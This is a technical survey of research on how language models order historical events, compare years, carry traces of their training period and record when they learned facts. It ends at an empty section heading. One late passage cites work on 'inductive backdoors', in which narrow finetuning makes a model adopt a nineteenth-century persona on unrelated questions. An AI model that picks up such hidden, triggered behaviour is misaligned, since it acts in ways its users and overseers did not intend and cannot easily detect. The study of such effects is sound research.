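Another error seems to come from misreading the question. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave models a paragraph and asked which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small chose the earlier event more than 85% of the time, though other models of the period did not. Guessing would be wrong only half the time, so these models must have had information about the order. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly stated that Russia's blockade of Azov came before the Treaty of Constantinople, but then answered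 with the blockade. Zhou's finding that the first-mentioned fact may be easier to retrieve cannot explain this error, because the model had already stated the right order. All three models are now old, and there seem to be no published results on this bias in current ones.

There is newer evidence that order of mention interferes with judgements about chronology. *Burn After Reading* (2025) found some sign of this in models that process images, which judged the order of two events more easily when the order of presentation matched the order of happening. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested current models on written narratives. For pairs of events in which one came before the other, accuracy was lower when the narrative told them in reverse:

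| Model | Told in order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

The study uses Allen's interval algebra, which distinguishes thirteen relations between two periods, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". A score below 50% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. When DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini gave a wrong answer about two events told in reverse order, that answer matched the order of the narrative about three quarters of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen.

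A statistical analysis that controlled for the distance between sentences and for the correct relation found no significant effect of reversal in any of the four language models. But it could hardly have found one, because the models also received a list of the events, and the correct relation was "after" exactly when the list put the later event first. Controlling for the correct relation therefore removed any influence of the list's order.

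The order of events in the list and their order in the narrative can both affect accuracy. The strongest models had the most trouble with flashbacks in which the list and the narrative both put the later event first. Gemini's accuracy on the pairs it answered, by contrast, fell to 37.5% and 23.2% in the two conditions where the list contradicted the chronology, regardless of the order the narrative used. The list's order, rather than the narrative's, seems to have misled it.

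## Putting historical events in order from memory

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and the *Titanic* sank in 1912. A language model that can give both years should also be able to identify which event came first, since it only has to compare two numbers. But several studies have found models that are much better at giving the years of events than at putting the events in order. The model's dates may be too imprecise to settle the order, or the model may have good dates and not use them.

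### Comparing a year in the prompt with the next one

The most detailed account of how a model compares years concerns GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They measured how well GPT-2 respects this with

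D = Σ_(y>s) p(y) − Σ_(y≤s) p(y)

where s is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of continuing with y. D is 1 if all the probability goes to later years and −1 if none does. GPT-2 averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues ran each sentence again with a start year ending in 01 and fed the results into the original run along one path at a time. For example, a part that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, which makes wrong answers more likely. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the prompt, where four MLPs do the comparison. The MLP in layer 8 mostly prepares the input for the later ones. Those in layers 9 and 10 favour every year after the start year, and the one in layer 11 favours roughly the first fifty years after it.

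When everything outside this circuit received the 01 version, GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its original score. When only the circuit received it, D fell to −0.366. No single neuron in layer 10 makes the comparison, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of favoured years up or down, but the ten most important neurons together perform a rough version of the comparison.

The circuit does not distinguish before from after in general. When the prompt gives 1732 as the year a war ended and GPT-2 has to fill in the year it started, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and still favours later years. It makes the same mistake with years BC. The start years also form an ordered curve in the activations that reach the MLPs, but removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered D only to 0.647, so GPT-2 may not depend much on the curve.

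### Comparing dates the model has to recall

In the GPT-2 task the year is already in the prompt, but to say whether one person was born before another, a model has to recall two years and compare them. El-Shangiti and colleagues propose that models first read each year from the kind of numeric direction that Heinzerling and Inui found, then compare the two. Their edits along that direction flipped answers, but the comparison step was unreliable.

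The questions covered only people whose relevant years Llama-3-8B had given correctly when asked directly. Its accuracy on 5,000 questions about who was born first still ranged from 50.0% to 75.6%, depending on the wording. "Was X born prior to Y?" worked best, while "Was X born first compared to Y?" did no better than guessing. For years of death, one wording reached 74.8% and the other nine stayed between 50.1% and 61.8%.

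Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar gap in a controlled setting. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the answers could not already be in the training text. They finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could learn to give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy and still fail to classify that month as odd or even after 25,000 examples. When the models compared two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, they did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples.

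The models did much better when they wrote down the stored fact before answering, but training them to do this did not improve their direct answers. A likely reason is that a model that recalls a fact partway through its layers has few layers left to use it. Once the fact is written down, the model can process it from the first layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made errors of this kind in May 2024, including on which of two politicians was born earlier. Their synthetic comparisons may overstate the difficulty for dates, because they used arbitrary rankings, such as one of universities, that the models had to learn from the examples. Years already have an order, which models encode to some extent, and Llama-3-8B's 75.6% shows that it can make some comparisons without writing anything down.

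### What imprecise dates would predict

Suppose a model's internal date for each event is the true year plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The error in the difference between two dates then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the model orders events g years apart correctly with probability

P = Φ(g / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 10 years, the model orders events 10 years apart correctly 76% of the time, since Φ(0.71) = 0.76. For events 30 years apart it is right 98% of the time. A model whose only problem is imprecision should therefore find distant events easy.

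Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested six models on events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 1750 to 2023. They left out events whose descriptions contained a year. They asked the models for the dates of 3,000 events, and separately asked which of two events came first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Year of event | Order, 1 year apart | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
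|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| Command R+ | 75.5 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |

Some of these figures look wrong. Jamba, Gemma and Qwen each have the same score at 1, 10 and 100 years, which is very unlikely for separate samples and suggests a mistake in the data or the table. The scoring checked whether a reply contained the expected answer, so refusals counted as errors. That could explain how Gemma scored below 50% on a choice between two events.

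The results for GPT-4 and Command R+ are more plausible, since accuracy mostly rises with distance. But accuracy rises too slowly for imprecision alone to explain the results. The last column below gives the σ that would produce GPT-4's score at each distance.

| Years apart | Expected with σ = 10 | GPT-4 | Implied σ (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 56.9% | 4 |
| 5 | 64% | 64.0% | 10 |
| 10 | 76% | 70.1% | 13 |
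| 30 | 98% | 79.4% | 26 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86.6% | 64 |

No single value of σ fits. A mixture of exact dates and very large errors would fit better, and such errors do occur. For example, Llama 3.1's worst date was off by more than 300 years.

Another calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. If GPT-4 can date 77% of events exactly, it can date both events in about 59% of pairs (0.77²). Sorting those pairs by date and guessing the rest would give 0.59 + 0.41/2, or 80%, for any two events from different years. GPT-4 did worse than this for events 1, 5 or 10 years apart. By the same reasoning, Command R+ should reach at least 78%, but it reached only 70% even for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 should reach 64% but stayed near 50%. Probes recover much rougher dates, but here the models could state the years and failed to use them to order the events.

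### Sorting longer lists

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, removed gaps in knowledge before testing how well models order events. Their interest came from finance, where researchers test a model's forecasts on past data by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. That instruction works only if the model can identify what came after the date.

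Researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each of over 1,000 twentieth-century events and kept only the events for which it gave the exact year. From these they chose 100, one for each year of the century. They then had GPT-4.1 sort shuffled lists of these events, with 20 lists of each length.

| Events in list | Spearman's correlation | Kendall's τ | Lists fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
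| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so τ = 0.88 means that 94% of pairs are in the right order. A ten-event list has 45 pairs, so at that score fewer than three are wrong on average, but even one wrong pair means the list is not an exact match.

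Exact-match scores fall sharply on longer lists while the correlations stay high, because a list counts as correct only if every pair of neighbouring events is in the right order. A ten-event list has nine such pairs. If each comparison is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole list is right 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time. For 20 events the figure is 14%, and for 50 it is below 1%, even though the model is no worse at comparing two events. When the events all come from a single century, each comparison also becomes harder as the list grows, because neighbours are about 17 years apart in a list of five but only about 5 years apart in a list of twenty.

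Imprecise dates could account for most of the results on lists of up to 20 events. With σ a little below 6 years, a model would order 94% of all pairs correctly. It would get about half of the five-event lists and slightly under a tenth of the ten-event lists fully right, close to what GPT-4.1 achieved. But GPT-4.1 had stated every one of these years exactly, and it still sorted the events as if it had only rough dates. The exact years were apparently not fully available to it while it was writing the list.

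Rough dates cannot fully explain the results. All the lists come from the same 100 events, so if the errors in the dates stayed the same, τ would not depend on the length of the list. Instead, it fell to 0.66.

A second experiment used events from the years 1 to 2025, most of them at least 50 years apart, so an error of 6 years in dating an event would almost never change the order. GPT-4.1 still got only 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists fully right, and none with 15 or more events. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman conclude that wide gaps make sorting easier, but the improvement was two more correct lists out of 20 for both five and ten events. Some of the errors probably arise in assembling the list; the model may, for example, lose track of which events it has already placed.

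A language model can also produce the right order by reciting a memorised sequence, without comparing dates. GPT-4.1 evidently did this when it was given 43 US presidents to sort. The researchers left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 sorted 36% of ten-name lists and 10% of twenty-name lists perfectly. With all 43 names, the correlation rose to 1.000, but no list was an exact match. In 95% of these runs, GPT-4.1 added names, always of real presidents. These must have been Cleveland and Trump, since everyone else was already on the list, and adding them moves later presidents down.

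Recitation is less useful for deciding whether several presidents were all alive at the same time, which requires checking whether the latest birth came before the earliest death. GPT-4.1 answered such questions in groups of six, half with the answer yes and half no. It was right 95% of the time for two presidents, 91% for three and 85% for four.

### Why the two studies disagree about pairs

GPT-4.1 ordered all 20 of its pairs correctly, while several of the models in the other 2025 study were close to chance. Part of the difference is sample size, since a model that is right 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about once in twenty attempts. GPT-4.1's pairs were also easier. Two random events from the list of 100 are 34 years apart on average, while Wallat and colleagues included many pairs from neighbouring years or the same year, and did not first check that the model could date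 both events. GPT-4.1 is also newer than any of the models in their study.

The form of the question probably matters too. GPT-4.1 had to put events in order, while the other models had to judge whether one event happened before another. A model that tends to answer yes will score about 50% on such questions, however well it can date the events. Llama-3-8B's results on birth years support this explanation, because it knew both people's birth years and still scored at chance with some wordings. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to test the same models on the same pairs in both forms.

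### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helped in the synthetic experiments. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort lists of presidents with and without this kind of reasoning, and GPT-5 sort them at several levels of effort. Claude with reasoning and GPT-5 at medium or high effort sorted every list perfectly, including the list of all 43 names. At low effort, GPT-5 made a mistake in 5% of the lists of 25. On long lists, GPT-5 at minimal effort and Claude without reasoning did about as badly as GPT-4.1.

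In a published example, Claude first wrote down the presidents' terms of office, marked those who were not on the list, and then gave its answer. This turns the task into sorting dates that are already in the text. The improvement is convincing for presidents, but they are an easy case because the whole sequence is familiar. The researchers did not test the reasoning models on the twentieth-century events that GPT-4.1 had failed to sort.

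There seem to be no published results on how well models from 2026 sort well-known events from memory. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests current models, but on events described in a passage. The closest evidence is in *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on. One task was to put small sets of Bangladeshi customs rules in chronological order with the dates removed.

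The best average accuracy across the benchmark's eight tasks was 68.5%. That average includes tasks other than sorting, such as finding the rule in force on a given date, so it does not show how well the models sort. Customs rules are also much less well known than presidents or famous events, and a model may get their order wrong because it never learned the dates, which it cannot work out by reasoning.

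## Traces of the period the training text comes from

A language model can carry traces of the period its training text comes from without recalling the date of any person or event. If that text comes from 2015, the model may predict the words, news and opinions of 2015 whatever text it is given. Researchers have studied these traces by comparing models finetuned on text from different years, shifting activations towards another era, and training models only on old books.

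### Time vectors

A model usually does worse on text from a different period than its training text, a problem researchers call temporal misalignment. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) measured this drop in performance in three sizes of T5, an older family of Google models. They finetuned separate copies on text from single years and tested each copy on every year. The main tasks were predicting news text from 2012 to 2016, summarising news articles from the same years, and identifying whether a Democrat or a Republican wrote tweets from 2015 to 2020.

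Performance fell steadily with each year of distance. For T5-3B, the largest of the three models, it fell by about 0.5% per year in news prediction, 6.4% in summarising and 7.7% in political affiliation. A straight line explained 88% to 93% of the variation in these scores.

Models also showed a seasonal pattern, in that one finetuned on news from one December had a small advantage on news from other Decembers. Nylund and colleagues finetuned T5-small separately on each of 58 months of news and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with the mean for each test month, a model's perplexity was on average 4.4% lower on text from the month it was finetuned on, about the same on that calendar month in other years, and 0.8% higher on all other months.

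To study the weights themselves, they subtracted the weights the model started from. If θ_pre lists all the starting weights and θ_t all the weights after finetuning on period t, the time vector is

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

The time vector τ_t is the difference between the weights of the model for period t and the starting weights. Time vectors were more similar when their periods were closer together, and models with more similar vectors tended to perform better on each other's periods. In news prediction, the correlation between cosine similarity and the change in perplexity, where lower is better, was between −0.74 and −0.87, depending on model size. For the other two tasks, where higher scores are better, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67.

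### Mixing two years to reach a third

If time vectors change gradually from year to year, a mixture of an early and a late one should suit the years between them. For periods j and k, the mixture is

τ_mix = ατ_j + (1 − α)τ_k

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose one weight in the model starts at 0.20, becomes 0.26 after finetuning on 2012, and becomes 0.22 after finetuning on 2016. Its entries in the two time vectors are 0.06 and 0.02. For 2014, halfway between, we set α = 0.5:

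0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04

The weight for 2014 is then 0.20 + 0.04, or 0.24. For 2013 we might use α = 0.75, which gives 0.25. The starting weight cancels out, so the method takes a weighted average of two finetuned models.

The table gives T5-3B's average scores for the years between the first and the last. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a reference summary, and F1 is the score for the political labels.

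| Model | News perplexity (lower is better) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Affiliation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on first year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Finetuned on last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Finetuned on the test year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

For political affiliation, the equal mixture closes 58% of the gap between the better of the two single-year models and the model finetuned on the right year. It closes 37% of the gap for news prediction and only 8% for summaries. Averaging two finetuned models can help for reasons unrelated to time, so the pattern of the gains is better evidence of a time effect than their size. The gains were generally largest in the middle year, and earlier years did best with a larger share of the earlier model. Mixtures of January and December models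 showed the same pattern for the months between. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) applies the method to document retrieval models and reports that the documents they return change smoothly with the mixture.

Reaching a future year is harder, because there is no later model to mix in. Nylund and colleagues assumed that they had labelled examples from an early year j but only unlabelled text from the later year k. They estimated the missing vector by analogy:

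τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + (α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM)

The superscript LM marks models finetuned only to predict text. The bracketed term is meant to capture how language changed between the two years. The method often improved scores on later years, especially for the larger models, but on political affiliation it did not help T5-small and lowered T5-large's scores for 2016 and 2017. The reported scores are the best from 324 combinations of the three multipliers. Scaling up the old vector alone sometimes helped too, though that adds no information about the later year.

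Averaging the vectors for all years equally did not produce a model that did well on every year. With T5-small, the averaged model's mean perplexity on news was 34.70, slightly worse than the best single-year model's 34.45 and much worse than the 29.17 of a model finetuned on all the years together. On the political affiliation task, the averaged model scored 0.61, well below the best single-year model's 0.71. When Nylund and colleagues trained one model on the political tweets month by month, its score on each year peaked when training reached the end of that year's data, so the order of training also affects performance.

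### Shifting activations instead of weights

Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, tried to correct temporal misalignment without any further finetuning. For a model trained on period s, they averaged its activations for text from s and for text from the target period t, and used the difference as a steering vector:

v = (average activation for t) − (average activation for s)

They then steered the model with α times this vector while it processed text from period t. They used the yearly T5-small models from the earlier study and steered only the last layer of the encoder, which processes the input, and the last layer of the decoder, which generates the answer.

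The largest gain in accuracy for any pair of years was 19.2%, but the average gains were modest. With test data from all years combined, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 71.7% for political affiliation, from 83.8% to 85.9% for deciding which of two AI conferences published a paper, and from 78.5% to 79.0% for naming the publisher of a news article.

The best value of α was 3 for political affiliation and 1 for conferences, but −2 for publishers. A negative value moves activations away from the target year and towards the training year. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to what changed over the years in each task. The mix of correct answers changed a lot in the first two tasks but stayed balanced in the publisher task, where mainly the vocabulary changed. It therefore helped to make new publisher articles look more like the ones the model had learned from.

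Suppose 60% of the tweets in the training year come from Democrats, but only 30% of those in the target year. From the training year to the target year, the average activation will shift towards whatever the model associates with Republicans. Adding that shift to the activations for every tweet makes the answer "Republican" more likely, which raises accuracy even if the model has learned nothing about the target year.

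Shin and colleagues tested this by taking their test examples from the training period and removing more and more examples of one class. Steering towards the altered set still raised accuracy, although no time had passed. Much of the apparent shift over time in these tasks may therefore be a change in how often each answer is correct. The same concern applies to the time vectors for political affiliation, since finetuning on one year's data also teaches a model that year's mix of answers.

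Steering vectors can also be interpolated. To move a model from 2015 to 2017, one adds two fifths of the vector for 2015 to 2020. These interpolated vectors also reduced the loss. Vectors extrapolated beyond the known years sometimes worked better than the exact ones and sometimes failed badly.

A time vector can change any weight, so it can store new words, facts or associations from the target period. The steering vector adds the same shift to every input and can only use what the model already contains, but it takes less compute, needs no labels and is easy to remove. Shin and colleagues tested the steering vector only on classification and small models, and with GPT-2 the results for publishers were quite different.

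### Moving a model's writing to an earlier era

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, steered Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B towards the Old, Middle and Early Modern periods of English and Chinese. They told each model to write as someone from the era, gave it tasks such as describing a wedding or explaining an eclipse, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average for modern answers to the same tasks to get a vector for the era, which they could combine with one from real historical texts. They also fitted a smooth curve through the points for the eras, so that a researcher could choose a position between two eras.

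When steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, the base version of Qwen began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". The steered model also predicted real texts from an era better when the vector matched that era. But the vectors encode much more than a date. The Old English vector made the model answer a Chinese request in Old English.

To see whether knowledge moved as well as style, An and colleagues asked for lists of things such as philosophers and inventions, and counted the share of items from after the target era. In the base version of Qwen, this share was 26% with the curve and 43% with separate vectors from the same mixture of generated and real text. In the instruction-tuned versions of all three models, however, the curve raised the share, for example from 31% to 42% in Llama. The scores varied so much between answers that the standard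 deviation was often as large as the average. By the study's definitions, the shares of items that are too late and items that fit the era should add up to 100%, but for one method in Qwen they were 34% and 36%, possibly because some answers contained nothing that could be dated.

An and colleagues then removed the main directions that separate modern sentences from archaic ones with the same meaning. In the base version of Qwen, the share of later items on a related test barely changed, from 19% to 17%. In Gemma it rose from 28% to 36%, and for the oldest era, removing the style generally let in more modern knowledge. The vectors probably contain some information about what belongs to an era, but the models seem to encode it together with the style.

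The study concludes that time forms a continuous path inside these models. But its tests of knowledge use only the three eras used to build the curve, and Old English alone covers 700 years. A smooth curve can pass through a few points whether or not the model represents the years between them, so the results are equally compatible with a model that represents only separate eras.

### Models trained only on old text

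Steering leaves modern knowledge in the weights, so it can still appear in the output. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. To keep modern language out of the instruction training too, they composed nearly every answer from words in a historical source passage, plus a short list of common function words.

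They compared TypewriterLM with similar models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Each model received a description of an event and its year, and they measured

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / (number of bytes in text)

A higher value means that the text is less predictable for the model.

| Model | Last year of training text | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
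|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Llama's ratio is based on only 38 events after 2023, so Llama is more useful as a control for the earlier decades. Its values there stay nearly flat, which shows that events after 1913 are not harder to predict in general and that the rise in the historical models reflects their training text. The rise begins shortly before each cutoff, perhaps because books about an event often appear years later.

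This measure does not separate facts from wording. The description of an event from 1964 may contain words, names and institutions that are absent from a 1913 model's training text, and the number 1964 would also be unusual as a date in that text. Luo and colleagues therefore asked the models to explain 1,744 events that a modern model could identify, and to give the year of each. An answer met the lenient standard if it gave correct information beyond the description, and the strict standard if it also gave the correct year.

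| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model that can explain almost no events will also leak almost none, so only the results for the larger models provide much evidence about their training data. For TypewriterLM, 0.6% is about seven of 1,168 events. The test may also miss some leaks, since a model can contain a fact but fail to produce it when the question is worded in only one way.

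Some leaks have a clear source. TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library's catalogue gave the year the series began, 1882, so later volumes passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model produced a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie-1930 has produced the correct name of the US president in 1936.

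### Writing from a particular year

Keeping later facts out does not ensure that a model can write as someone from 1850 or 1910. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a context. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 might judge the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's book says that Indians had introduced such education before Macaulay wrote about it. One wrong answer, taken from an official British report of 1882, gives Macaulay the credit.

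For models with open weights, Underwood and colleagues checked whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability per token than the wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which it did.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
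| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Some modern models did worse than random guessing at filling in text because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in modern prose than to correct answers in old prose. Finetuning Qwen on period text quadrupled its score on this task but slightly lowered its knowledge score. Both changes would be expected if the finetuning mainly altered the probabilities the model assigns to different wordings.

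In the second test, the models wrote their own answers, and Claude models compared these with authentic ones. On the writing tasks, real passages from the period would score 90 on average. Separate classifiers estimated the date of the prose and scored how closely it resembled real historical writing. A resemblance score of 100 meant that they could not tell the two apart.

| Model | Filling in text | Writing | Knowledge | Average date error (years) | Resemblance |
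|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 finetuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

The models rank in almost the opposite order to what their training text would lead one to expect. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gives far better answers than Talkie-1930, although most of its training text is modern. Part of the reason is that Talkie is smaller and follows complicated instructions poorly. But Talkie also misses the requested date by more, and its prose tends to sound too modern. Its training text covers the whole century, probably with more from the later decades, and nothing in the training forces it to distinguish writing from 1840 from writing from 1920.

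The average date errors understate how far individual answers miss, because an answer that sounds ten years too old cancels one that sounds ten years too modern. The low resemblance scores show that even the best modern models do not write quite like people of the period. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate, for instance by adding "thee" and "thou" where no one would have used them, or by making female characters excessively pious. The models can often detect the problem. When they had to choose between an authentic answer and their own poor one, models that reason before answering chose the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time.

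The description of the context guides a model's writing. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, its score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3. A date alone may have much less effect over a short period. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), telling a model to write fiction as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 made no measurable difference. The average similarity was 0.580 among the dated texts, 0.581 among the undated ones, and 0.580 between the two groups. Literary fiction may have changed too little in those years for the measure to detect.

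### Vocabulary and facts

Luo and colleagues separated style from subject matter with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed items that required knowledge from after 1800, then had Claude rewrite some of the rest in old-fashioned prose, turning "baking cookies" into "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten |
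|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Talkie-1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but changing the prose had opposite effects on the old and modern models. So for everyday scenes, the period of the training text shows up mainly in the language a model handles well. Such a test measures little factual knowledge, because a scene about frying an egg doesn't depend on facts such as who is president.

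A model can store traces of its training period outside the vectors for individual words. Nylund and colleagues took a T5-small model finetuned on political tweets from 2015, replaced some of its parts with those of the 2020 model, and tested the result on tweets from 2020. Replacing the embeddings, the input vectors for individual tokens, left the score at 0.590. Replacing everything else raised it to 0.799, the same as for the full 2020 model. The embeddings mattered more for news prediction, where replacing the other weights gave only about half of the full improvement. Predicting a new word depends directly on its vector, while judging a tweet's politics depends more on how the model combines words, and perhaps on how common each party is in the data.

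### An assumed date

A model could also behave as if it were living in a particular year, but training on old text does not automatically produce this. When asked to define words, TypewriterLM described a "train" as cars drawn by a locomotive but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by horses, and it explained "matches" as the act of matching, without mentioning the kind used to light a fire. These answers come from different parts of its two centuries of training text, so they do not suggest one particular year.

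*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported stronger evidence from a model finetuned on outdated names for birds. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), this narrow training could make the model adopt the persona of someone in the nineteenth century, even on questions unrelated to birds. Ye and colleagues describe checking for such a persona by asking questions such as "what year is it?" and having another model judge whether the answers come from someone living at that time.

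Researchers don't agree on what causes these side effects. Some propose that finetuning selects one of the many personas a model can already imitate, in this case a writer who would naturally use the old names. Others attribute such effects to ordinary learning from the training examples, or to the way the model arranges concepts internally. If the first proposal is right, finetuning a model on a little of an era's vocabulary can also lead it to repeat that era's facts and opinions, because the model already associates them with the same kind of writer.

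A model that adopts a persona from an earlier period may still show other signs of the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned eight models on text with shifted years, but the year implied by the models' use of tense moved to the target in only one of them. A model could therefore write like a Victorian, and even name a Victorian year, while its choice of tense still follows its original training data.

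## When the model learned something

Cleopatra died in 30 BC, but text about her may first appear on the last day of a model's training. Training-order recency depends only on when the model was trained on the information, unlike a time vector, which reflects the period the text comes from. *Fresh in memory*, by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, provides the main evidence that activations reflect training order.

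### Six stages of finetuning

The researchers started with Llama-3.2-1B and a database of 16,000 famous people. They replaced the names with made-up aliases such as "sjdhf" so that the model couldn't use what it had read about these people in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups of about 2,600 and finetuned the model on one group after another, going through each group's data five times. The data were short questions and answers about details such as birth dates, occupations and nationalities. The groups were otherwise similar, so the era a person lived in didn't indicate when the model had been trained on them. A second version of the data used aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and much more varied sentences.

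Afterwards they asked the model questions such as "What does sjdhf mean?" or "Who is sjdhf?" and recorded its activations before it answered. The finetuning data had included the aliases but not these questions. All aliases in a version have the same number of tokens, so activations at the same position in the prompt can be compared across people.

For each stage k, they averaged the activations at one layer and token position over the people from that stage to get c_k. The difference c₆ − c₁ points from the oldest stage to the newest. They computed this difference for four test questions in each of two finetuning runs and averaged the eight results to get an axis a. The position of stage k on this axis is c_k · a, apart from scaling.

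In all four plotted runs, the six averages fell along the axis in the order of training. Two of these runs were not used to find the axis, and a random direction would have only a 1 in 720 chance of ordering six averages correctly. Each run's averages also lay close to a straight line in the plotted plane, but they formed a slight curve in another plane, so the straightness depends partly on the choice of plane.

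### Why two late stages can order the earlier ones

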